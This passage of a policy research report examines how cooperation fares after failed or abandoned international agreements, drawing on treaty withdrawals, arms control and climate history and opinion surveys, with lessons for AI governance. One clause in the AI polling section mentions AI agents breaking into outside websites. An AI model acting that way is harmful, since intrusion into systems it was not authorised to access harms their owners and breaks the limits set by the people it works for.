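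Both statements can be true because an exit can raise the risk of further exits while that risk remains small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 39 states left in an organization has a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves is about 4%. If a recent exit triples each state's chance to 0.3%, the chance that at least one leaves rises to about 11%. The exit is contagious in this example, but there is still an almost 90% chance that no other state leaves that year.

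Part of the disagreement may also come from how the 2019 article is summarized. The brief cites it for the narrower claim that other states are more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful state does. Departures from UNIDO fit this pattern, at least after 2012. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that states may leave close together because they share a grievance, rather than because one exit prompted another. Canada left the International Whaling Commission in 1982, Iceland left in 1992, and Japan announced its withdrawal in 2018. All three objected to the ban on commercial whaling.

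The 222 treaties Schmidt studied had 572 unilateral exits, an average of about 1.6 per treaty after the first exit. Later exits were therefore not rare, though some may have come decades afterwards and for unrelated reasons.

An exit that goes badly can discourage others from leaving. After the British vote to leave the European Union, support for integration rose in other member countries, whose citizens could watch how difficult and costly the departure was. Refusing to sign a declaration does no comparable visible harm that would deter others, so it is easier to imitate. But governments also have less need of an example, since any that dislikes a voluntary text can decline it without waiting for the United States to do so first.

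### Applying the results to refusals and failed talks

All this evidence concerns commitments that states had already made, so Schmidt's 7.9% cannot be used to estimate how much refusing to sign the Paris AI declaration harmed the United States and Britain. The refusals broke no shared obligation, which should make the damage smaller. But they were very public and came from two major powers, and both features were associated with larger effects in Schmidt's data. No study shows the net effect of these differences.

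Governments that worked on the Paris text and wanted American support had much more reason to mind a refusal than the outsiders in Schmidt's data had to mind a withdrawal. Those outsiders had not joined the treaty that the other state left, and many may have had little interest in it. The result for outsiders therefore doesn't establish that a refusal does no harm.

Schmidt's measure would also miss most of the possible harm, because it counts treaty ratifications and AI diplomacy has produced very few treaties. One is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but even there the measure could detect an effect on the United States only if the country ratified the convention and other governments then had to decide whether to join.

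The finding that states often return applies better to AI agreements. A state that rejoins an organization usually has to pay dues and accept its rules again, but a government that refused one AI declaration can sign the next while taking on almost no obligations, as the United States and Britain did in New Delhi. Signing a later declaration is therefore weaker evidence of renewed commitment than rejoining an organization.

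The survival statistics do not cover the AI summits, which have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Heinkelmann-Wild's results suggest that such a loose arrangement would be more fragile than a formal organization. He comes closest to studying a refusal to sign, because he counts some "soft" withdrawals, in which the United States stayed out of a treaty it had signed or stopped all its funding without formally leaving. His examples of broken commitments include the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, both of which the United States had signed, unlike the Paris AI summit declaration. Whether a withdrawal was soft or formal made no statistically clear difference to the institution's resilience.

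None of the results extends to talks that end without an agreed text, because such talks have no members to compare with outsiders, no exit date and no institution whose survival can be tracked. The states involved may also have trusted each other less from the start than states that concluded a treaty. Histories of individual accords that governments failed to conclude or bring into force are a closer match for a case like the autonomous weapons negotiations.

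## Five failed accords on weapons and climate, and what followed

The forum that disappointed supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty in November 2026 had also failed to ban landmines in 1996 and to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions in 2006. Both times, a group of willing states concluded a ban elsewhere within about two years. Governments took far longer to recover from some other failures. More than 21 years separated the first plan to control atomic energy from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the biological weapons talks that broke down in 2001 have still not produced a way to check compliance. The naval limits that collapsed in 1936 had no successor that included Japan before the Second World War.

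### The Baruch Plan and the long wait for nuclear agreements

The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. In June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, beginning with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

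Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order: states would first outlaw and destroy atomic weapons, then negotiate controls. Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs under Baruch's plan, and the Americans would have to disarm without being able to tell whether anyone else was building bombs under the Soviet one. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The commission stopped meeting in 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

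*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

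The order of events suggests that the conflict came before the failure, since both governments were preparing for a world without an agreement before they knew the talks would fail. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Harry Truman signed a law in August 1946 that cut off nuclear information even to Britain, while the commission was still in its first months.

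The next agreement took a decade to reach. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful nuclear energy in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. By then the American stockpile had grown from about ten weapons to around 30,000, and four more countries had tested nuclear bombs.

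The new agreements required much less than Baruch had proposed. States kept their own reactors and uranium, and the agency inspected some of them to check that no material was being diverted to weapons. The 1968 treaty let five countries keep their bombs while the other members promised not to build any. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's summary, that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping the weapons from spreading. If so, the gap was long because interests took a long time to change, and it would probably have been about as long if Baruch had never presented a plan.

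A milder proposal might have fared better, since Baruch's insistence on removing the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object. But the larger obstacle was the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

### Naval limits that recovered once and then collapsed

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922 that limited their battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The members scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built, and agreed to start building almost no new battleships for ten years. They limited the size of each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of ship, but not the number of cruisers. Their navies promptly began to compete in building cruisers of the largest permitted size.

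A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to close this gap and failed. France and Italy declined to take part. The British wanted many small cruisers to guard long trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones for the Pacific. Relations between London and Washington worsened, and early in 1929 Congress authorized 15 new cruisers.

Less than three years after the failure, the same countries met in London and reached an agreement. Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, who had both taken office in 1929, settled most of the dispute between themselves before the conference opened. The negotiators also set separate limits for cruisers with large and small guns, so each navy could have more of the kind it preferred. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on all their main types of warship, but France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty.

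The next failure was permanent. At London, Japan had accepted a lower ratio than it wanted, and many of its naval officers regarded the treaty as a humiliation. The prime minister who had accepted it was shot by a nationalist in November 1930 and died the next year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, and in December 1934 gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

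Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how several treaties end, including the Washington treaty, and finds that they mostly regulate what happens when a single state wants to leave. Under the Washington treaty, notice from one member ended the agreement for all five. Britain and the United States therefore lost their legal limits on each other because of their quarrel with Japan.

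The members met in London again in December 1935. Japan demanded naval parity with Britain and the United States, and left on 15 January 1936 when they refused. Ten weeks later Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan. They dropped the limits on total tonnage, capped the size and guns of individual ships, and promised to tell each other in advance what they would build.

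Even this modest treaty depended on Japan, which had not joined it. Its members had agreed to return to larger guns if Japan did not accept the new limit by April 1937, and Japan did not. In 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, while Japan was building two much larger ones.

The byproduct account explains 1936 well. Japan invaded Manchuria three years before it gave notice, so relations were declining long before the exit. Schmidt did not find this pattern in his data on treaty withdrawals. Naval relations between Britain and the United States recovered after 1927 because neither country seriously expected to fight the other. By 1936 Japan wanted to dominate China, and a fleet limited to 60% of the American one was an obstacle to that.

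The case also makes it harder to compare failed agreements with successful ones. The 1930 treaty succeeded by any ordinary measure, but resentment of it strengthened the Japanese officers who wanted to end naval limits. A less ambitious agreement might have made later negotiations easier.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no formal means of verification. In 1995 a group of its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, which would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to 218 pages of proposed compromises, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service.

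The United States rejected the chairman's draft of the protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would do little to deter cheating and that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk. He added that no changes could make it acceptable and that his government opposed the idea of a binding protocol. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that some fifty states, nearly all the participants, had endorsed the draft as a basis for finishing the work.

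Four months earlier, the Bush administration had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the other parties were carrying on without the United States. The biological weapons negotiators discussed doing the same but decided against it. Many said that an agreement would be meaningless without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry. Some diplomats also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, leaving only the states that favoured the protocol to police each other.

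The reaction to the announcement fits Guzman's point that surprises change reputations. Rissanen found the first statements fairly restrained, partly because press reports had prepared everyone for the rejection of the text. But the rejection of any protocol at all came as a shock. The group then spent three weeks trying and failing to agree on a report on its own work, mainly because some countries wanted to blame the United States in it.

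In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to set permitted quantities of dangerous agents, which Ward believes would have protected an illegal programme from challenge. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to subject national export controls to international review and to abolish the Australia Group, an arrangement among mainly Western suppliers that restricts sales of sensitive equipment. Because the talks worked by consensus, any of these states could have blocked the protocol until the others met its demands.

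Ward is plainly sympathetic to the American position, and other evidence is less clear. Rissanen describes Iran and Cuba as more willing than ever to work with the chairman's text in the last days before the rejection. But some diplomats suspected that delegations had rushed to endorse the text because they knew the United States would reject it, so they could get credit for supporting it without having to comply with it. Australia pointed out at the time that the other participants also had serious differences. Nobody can now tell how many of the fifty would have accepted a final version.

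American opposition began before 2001. The United States blocked negotiations on verification in 1991, under the elder George Bush, and the talks could start only after Bill Clinton changed that policy. In 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not revive the protocol either. Three administrations from both parties took this position over 18 years, so it looks more like a settled judgement about national interest than a reaction to one bad negotiation.

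The convention survived. Its members have held annual meetings since 2003, as *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes. It had 189 members by August 2025, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. But cooperation on verification stopped almost completely. The Arms Control Association observed that for years the members kept even the word "verification" out of their final documents "in deference to U.S. sensibilities".

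In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose mandate includes verification, a subject they had sidelined for over two decades, according to *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023). *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) reports that the group held three days of constructive talks on verification in December 2023. It adds that investigators can now use open-source data and microbial forensics, which traces the origin of a germ, in ways they could not in the 1990s. *Possible Models of BWC Verification* (Revill, 2024) suggests that governments need not copy the chemical weapons treaty's inspections, which the failed protocol would largely have done.

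The United States seemed to change its position in September 2025, when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) was more critical, noting that Trump spent under two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. When the working group met in August 2026, the American delegation raised questions about describing verification measures as "legally-binding".

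By the end of that session, members had agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create two bodies, one to advise on science and technology and one to promote cooperation in biology, and would set out how discussions of verification should continue. But members have agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole, and if they don't, nobody is bound by any of it, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections, and the group still works by consensus.

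NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members are still divided over export controls on biological materials and technology, the subject on which Ward thought the protocol would have failed. This disagreement predates the protocol's failure in 2001, so it cannot be a result of it. But the failure probably kept the subject closed to negotiation for longer. If Mahley had rejected only the text, the group might have continued with a new draft, as most of its members wanted.

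### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments finished revising the landmine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in May 1996. Many countries and a large international campaign wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, but the convention's members, working by consensus, agreed only that such mines must be detectable and that those laid outside marked and guarded areas must disable themselves after a time. States could take up to nine years to meet some of these requirements.

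Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty within 14 months. Austria supplied a draft, and the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for a delay and an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other countries refused, and the United States did not sign. In December, 122 countries signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and requires members to clear them from their territory.

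The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs fail to explode and later kill civilians. In November 2006 the members of the convention would not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway announced its own talks, 107 countries adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty.

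In these two cases the failure itself seems to have contributed to what followed. The supporters and opponents of a ban wanted much the same things before and after May 1996, so a change in their interests does not explain the 1997 treaty. But the supporters had learned that they would not get a ban from the consensus forum. If its members had agreed to phase the mines out over 15 years, for example, many moderate governments would probably have settled for that, and fewer would have attended the talks Canada hosted.

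Forum shifting also had a drawback. In 2011, the United States and other large military powers used the old forum to back a weaker agreement that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Some fifty states, many of them members of the stricter treaty, opposed it because they thought it would legitimize the newer weapons. The talks collapsed, and the countries with the largest stocks remained under no specific limits. Whether that was a loss depends on whether those countries would have kept a weak agreement, and whether stigma from the stricter treaty has led them to show more restraint.

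Their absence later weakened the treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which uses both weapons in Ukraine and never accepted either ban. Most members of the two treaties do not border such a country and have stayed.

### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

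At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets only for rich countries. The main disagreement, over what developing countries should have to do, long predated the conference. In 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions. China and India would not accept binding targets while their people were so much poorer than those in rich countries.

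On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a three-page accord. Countries would submit their own pledges, rich countries would provide money, and all would aim to keep warming below 2°C. Several governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to the accord's content or to the way a few countries had negotiated it in private. Because the conference works by consensus, it "took note" of the accord without giving it formal standing.

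The members met again a year later in Cancún, as their annual schedule required, and formally adopted most of the accord's contents. Only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto. In 2011 the members agreed to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all members, which they concluded in Paris in December 2015.

Copenhagen was an unusual failure because the rejected text supplied much of the design that later succeeded. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. It must report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it has no legal obligation to meet its targets. Dropping binding targets ended the dispute over who should be bound by them. A November 2014 deal in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together also helped. A Boston Review essay from about 2020 calls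 American and Chinese cooperation a necessary condition of the agreement.

The recovery looks smaller when measured by emissions. The same essay cites Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national policies, as finding that only Morocco and Gambia were cutting emissions fast enough to meet the Paris goal. It also argues that cheap renewable energy, activism and extreme weather did at least as much to raise ambition as the agreement did. This is close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of a shallow agreement.

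A shallow agreement may also be harder to destroy. In 2020, when the American departure from the Paris Agreement took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea were aiming for net-zero emissions by 2050. Many analysts had predicted a devastating blow to the agreement when Trump promised to leave. The United States returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and too little time has passed to know whether other countries will react differently to the second departure.

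### Three explanations of recovery

The table compares the cases. It treats the naval conference of 1927 and the two weapons bans separately, because each had its own aftermath.

| Failure | Kind of failure | Time to the next agreement | Major powers in that agreement | Change in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No text agreed | 10 years to the nuclear agency's statute, 21 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union and Britain; France and China joined the treaty in 1992 | National ownership with inspections instead of international ownership |
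| Geneva naval conference, 1927 | No text agreed | Under 3 years | United States, Britain and Japan; France and Italy in part | Separate limits for two kinds of cruiser |
| Naval limits, 1936 | Withdrawal and lapse | 10 weeks to a weaker treaty; none with Japan before the war | United States, Britain and France; Italy from 1938 | Limits on each ship instead of on whole fleets |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No text agreed | None on verification; a new mandate after 21 years | Not applicable | Advisory bodies proposed first, with verification still under discussion |
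| Landmines, 1996 | Weak text | 19 months | Britain and France, but not the United States, Russia or China | Full ban, adopted without a consensus rule |
| Cluster munitions, 2006 | No mandate to negotiate | 2 years | The same as for landmines | Ban on nearly all types, adopted without a consensus rule |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Text noted but not adopted | 1 year to Cancún, 6 to Paris | All | Targets that each country chooses |

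A standing forum may help talks recover quickly, since governments need not persuade anyone to call a new meeting, but it does not guarantee recovery. It clearly helped after Copenhagen. However, members of the biological weapons convention have met every year since 2003 and avoided verification for most of that time. The United Nations also kept discussing nuclear disarmament through the 1950s without much result, and for landmines the standing forum was the obstacle.

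The difference between Cancún and the biological weapons talks has more to do with who objected. The chair in Cancún could overrule Bolivia because the agreement could work without it. Overruling the United States in 2001 would not have helped, because a biological weapons agreement needed American participation. A standing forum therefore speeds recovery when the important states already agree, but can preserve a veto when they do not.

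Both weapons bans came about because a group of states could proceed without the holdouts. That does not explain why fifty states gave up on the biological weapons protocol, or why three naval powers went ahead in 1936 and achieved so little. Those outcomes depend on what each state gains from its own restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 4 units of military strength by giving up a weapon. If the weapon is a landmine and the state gains 5 units from safer farmland at home, it should join the ban whatever others do. If the weapon is a battleship and the state gains 6 units only when its rival also gives up its own, it should join only if the rival does.

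A weapon can move from one category to the other, as mines did for Poland and the Baltic states. Before 2022, these countries saw little military need for mines. Once a Russian attack seemed more likely, the disadvantages of doing without them came to outweigh the benefits, although the treaty had not changed.

Judging by the two bans, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would need about two years to agree on a text if they left the old forum. The treaty would protect people from the weapons of states that signed it. A limit on the most powerful AI models would be more like a naval treaty, because neither the United States nor China would gain much security by limiting only its own models, and a treaty among smaller countries could not replace one between them.

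Of the three explanations, a changed design fits the cases best, since every recovery involved one. But this is partly true by definition, because states rarely sign a text they have just refused, so almost any later agreement will look different. The explanation also covers opposite changes in design. After the Baruch Plan and Copenhagen, governments reduced what they asked of everyone and brought nearly all the major powers in, whereas after the weak results on mines and cluster munitions, they asked for more and left major powers out. No case combined stronger obligations with fuller participation among the major powers, except perhaps the London treaty of 1930, which lasted six years.

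Redesigning a treaty did not bring agreement when the parties' interests were too far apart. The naval powers offered Japan a very different treaty in 1936, but it still refused because it objected to having a smaller navy than the others. Inspections of national reactors could not have settled the nuclear dispute in 1946 either, because one side had all the bombs.

### How famous cases mislead

These cases were chosen to include both recoveries and lasting losses, so the proportion of each does not indicate how often governments recover from a failure. The record is also skewed because people remember failed agreements that were followed by something impressive or terrible, and forget those after which little happened.

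The distortion can be large. Suppose that 100 agreements fail and governments later replace only 20 of them. If historians write about 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, mostly ones that came before wars, two-thirds of the cases in their books will be recoveries, although the true rate is one in five. If historians preferred disasters, their books would understate the recovery rate instead.

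The powers that limited their battleships in 1922 also signed a treaty in Washington on submarines and poison gas. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts that not all of them ratified it. France objected to the rules on submarines, so the treaty never took effect. Three years later, governments left submarines out and agreed in Geneva to ban the use of chemical weapons, adding biological weapons at Poland's suggestion. Few people would list the 1922 treaty among the great failures of diplomacy, because governments reached a new agreement so quickly.

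The choice of "next agreement" is another source of error. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as the next agreement after the Baruch Plan only because historians have connected the two. Governments will eventually sign something on almost any important subject, so a long series of failures will appear to end in success. The table's measures of delay and change in content reduce this problem but do not remove it.

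The cases are also not independent. Norway copied Canada's method, and the biological weapons negotiators of 2001 made their decision with Kyoto in mind. Because some governments were imitating or avoiding what others had done, the seven rows contain less information than seven independent cases would.

A better test would use cases whose outcomes are not yet known, such as the biological weapons talks. The working group meets for the last time from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the convention's review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". If later cooperation depends on a standing forum, a failure in December should lead to a new mandate in 2027. If it depends on a willing group, supporters of the draft should move some of the work elsewhere. Individual delegates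 have already wondered whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged attacks. If neither happens until Iran, Russia or the United States changes its position, the earlier conflict will again be the better explanation.

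## Surveys of public support and trust after a failure

A government that wants to revive a failed agreement needs support at home as well as willing partners, especially if the next agreement would cost its voters money. After a failure, voters may decide that restraint is pointless if other countries won't also hold back. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate policy, where they can ask people about the 2015 Paris Agreement and an actual withdrawal from it.

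### When other countries don't do their part

*Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) is the closest test. In late 2016, the researchers surveyed 3,000 people in Chinese cities and 3,007 people in the United States, and randomly assigned them to six groups. One group received no information. The other five saw real figures on how their own country's coal use had changed, and four of these also saw real figures for other countries. In one of the four, Americans saw China's figures and Chinese participants saw America's. The other three saw an increase in Britain, an increase in unnamed countries or a decrease in unnamed countries.

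Participants then chose five times between two invented climate agreements. The agreements differed at random in their cost to households, legal force, membership, decision-making rules and compensation for affected areas. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters. In both countries, people liked an agreement less if it cost more, left out major emitters or had weak legal force. The most popular combination had about an 80% chance of being chosen in China and about 90% in the United States. The least popular had about a 25% chance in China and 15% in the United States.

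Bad news about other countries had little effect on these choices, and practically none in China. The clearest decline that Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer describe followed the news about British coal, which cut support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points but left it above 75%. Their statistical method keeps only effects that stand out from chance, so they may have missed small ones. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became keener to include China and to give the agreement formal legal force.

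Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggest that people now see cutting emissions as the right thing to do even when others don't. They acknowledge that people also have a reason to support burning less coal whatever other countries do, because it cleans the local air. Most Chinese participants misunderstood the trend in China's coal use, but excluding these participants barely changed the results.

A bigger problem is that participants had to pick one of the two agreements each time, so even someone who had lost all faith in climate agreements would have picked one. The experiment is good evidence that bad news does not change what people want in an agreement, but weak evidence that they still want one.

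Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, avoided this problem by asking whether people approved of a policy. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a national carbon tax. Support was 53% if the country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same. The 53% was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so other countries' participation could decide whether a majority supported the tax. Their participation also led people to expect that the tax would bring more benefit and that its costs would be shared more fairly. It made almost no difference among participants who read that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage from climate change.

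A failure that leaves a country acting alone might therefore reduce support by about six points. But none of the participants read that another country had refused to join or had broken a promise, which might annoy them more than the country simply not taking part.

Governments sometimes protect themselves by promising to act only if others do. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested such promises in three experiments across ten major emitters. Only unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious climate policy. If AI policy is similar, an American offer to slow AI development once China agrees to would win over few Chinese citizens.

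### When a government stays out

A government's refusal to join an agreement can also change what its people want from it. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine the year 2021. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, while others read that it had refused to join. All then compared a 25% cut, costing the average household $32 a month, with doing nothing and with a 10% cut costing $10 a month. In another experiment, with 1,248 people, they varied the size of the pledge.

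| What the US government did | Prefer a 25% cut to doing nothing | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to join | 64% | 36% |
| Pledged 10% | 76% | 28% |
| Pledged 25% | 78% | 65% |
| Pledged 30% | 69% | 57% |

Joining with a 25% pledge raised support for a 25% cut, even though the agreement has no penalties. Support rose by 14 points when the alternative was to do nothing, and by 29 points when it was the cheaper cut. When the alternative was to do nothing, support rose more among Republicans (from 46% to 66%) than among Democrats (from 76% to 86%).

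Every participant read that the government had either joined or refused, with no neutral group for comparison. The differences that Tingley and Tomz describe as the effect of a pledge may therefore come as much from the refusal lowering support as from the pledge raising it. The questions also reminded participants which policies would honour the pledge and which would break it, a reminder real voters often don't get. Most participants who read about a refusal still wanted to cut emissions, so a refusal seems mainly to reduce support for the more expensive options.

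A 10% pledge made the smaller cut look sufficient, so support for the larger cut fell below its level with no pledge. An AI safety text that set a low standard might similarly weaken support for stricter rules. Most AI summit declarations contain no target that voters could use as a benchmark, so governments probably gain little of the benefit seen in this experiment by signing one and lose little by refusing.

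### Following a leader or losing confidence

Arias and Bassan-Nygate summarize their working paper on the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). In early January 2025, they showed Americans expert forecasts that the United States would probably leave the agreement, would probably stay, or might do either. People who read that it would probably leave expressed less support for the agreement, especially Republicans. After Donald Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January, the researchers contacted some of the same people again and found that support among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 points.

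The 9.3-point fall comes from a before-and-after comparison, with no comparison group that had not heard about the withdrawal. Trump's many other announcements in his first weeks in office may also have contributed to the fall. The January experiment assigned information at random, which makes it more believable that the withdrawal caused at least part of the fall.

Confidence in the agreement fell mainly among Republicans, which suggests that many were following a leader they trusted. If people had concluded from the withdrawal that the agreement was useless, Democrats should have lost confidence in it too. Republicans' beliefs about climate change did not shift noticeably. Republicans who read in January that withdrawal was likely became less supportive of international law in general, but the announcement itself caused no further drop.

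In Argentina, a forecast that the country itself might leave the Paris Agreement also reduced support for the agreement, and seems to have reduced support for human rights and security institutions. News of the American exit had much less effect, slightly weakening concern about the climate but not meaningfully changing support for the agreement or international law. In this respect the Argentine public resembles the outsiders in Schmidt's treaty data, although Argentina was a member of the agreement that the United States had left.

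Americans have been divided by party over leaving international organizations. In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) report four experiments from 2018 and 2020. In the first, participants read about an economic organization that had failed to deliver what the United States wanted, and 42% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats favoured leaving it. Support for leaving was 12% among people who read no argument for it and 25% among those who read that the organization harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalization or cost too much.

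The framing experiment in 2020 found a smaller increase, of about 6%, which came mainly from independents. Some participants instead read a deliberately dull reason for leaving, that the organizations' headquarters needed to move. On three of the four measures, including approval of the policy, the effect of this reason was statistically indistinguishable from that of an appeal to the national interest. People may therefore respond to being given a reason, whatever it is.

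Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also had people choose between imaginary presidential candidates. Candidates who proposed leaving flawed organizations gained about 5 points among Republicans but lost 6 to 10 among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents. In one version of the experiment, these reactions averaged out to nearly zero. Polls that report only the national average can therefore fail to show that a withdrawal has made an institution popular with one party and unpopular with the other.

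Nobody has followed these reactions for long enough to say whether they last. Arias and Bassan-Nygate finished their second round of interviews on 27 February 2025, less than six weeks after the announcement. Friedhoff and Goldsmith's *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It* found that most Americans still supported the agreement after Trump's first announcement in 2017. Near the end of Trump's first term, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that 65% of respondents preferred to stay in imperfect organizations. These figures rule out a collapse in support but not a gradual decline. Republican support that stayed low even after a Republican president had rejoined the agreement would be better evidence of lasting damage.

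### AI polls before and after Paris

Polls on AI provide less direct evidence than the climate experiments, but they show that many people were uneasy well before February 2025. Brookings describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions asked between 2014 and 2023, in which the American and British publics were generally more worried than optimistic about AI's effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on large surveys from 2024 to 2026, reports that nervousness is growing even though majorities in most countries expect more benefit than harm. People in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

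The regional pattern of scepticism does not match which countries signed the AI declaration in Paris. France and Germany signed and Britain did not, but all three are in the sceptical region. Growing nervousness is no better evidence of the failure's effect, because the same period brought much more powerful models, a new American government and AI agents that broke into outside websites.

The timing of the surveys makes any effect of the Paris summit harder to find. Ipsos (2025) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google four months before the summit. Pew Research Center (2025) published a study of 25 countries eight months after it, and YouGov polled several Western countries in September and December 2025. The difference between two organizations' results is not a reliable measure of change, because they used different questions and covered different countries. Annual surveys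 that repeat their questions are better, but they can't separate the summit's effect from the effects of everything else that happened during the year.

The effect also depends on how many people heard about the refusals. Americans often miss major news about international agreements. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite a 2022 Pew poll in which only 58% knew that a new trade agreement had replaced NAFTA, which Trump had attacked throughout his 2016 campaign. News of a summit declaration probably reached fewer people.

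If, to use invented numbers, 20% of the public heard that their government had not signed and trust in AI regulation fell by 5 points among them, trust in the whole population would fall by only 1 point. If pollsters interviewed 1,000 people before the summit and 1,000 after, chance alone could produce a difference of more than 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point fall, they would need about 39,000 people in each survey. Polls of the usual size could therefore show no change even if the refusals had affected everyone who noticed them.

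### Support for rules and for cooperation

Most American voters still wanted AI rules after their government refused to sign the Paris text. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in May 2026 considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation and 8% preferred the reverse. Both questions concern national rules, so the answers are weak evidence of confidence in international agreements.

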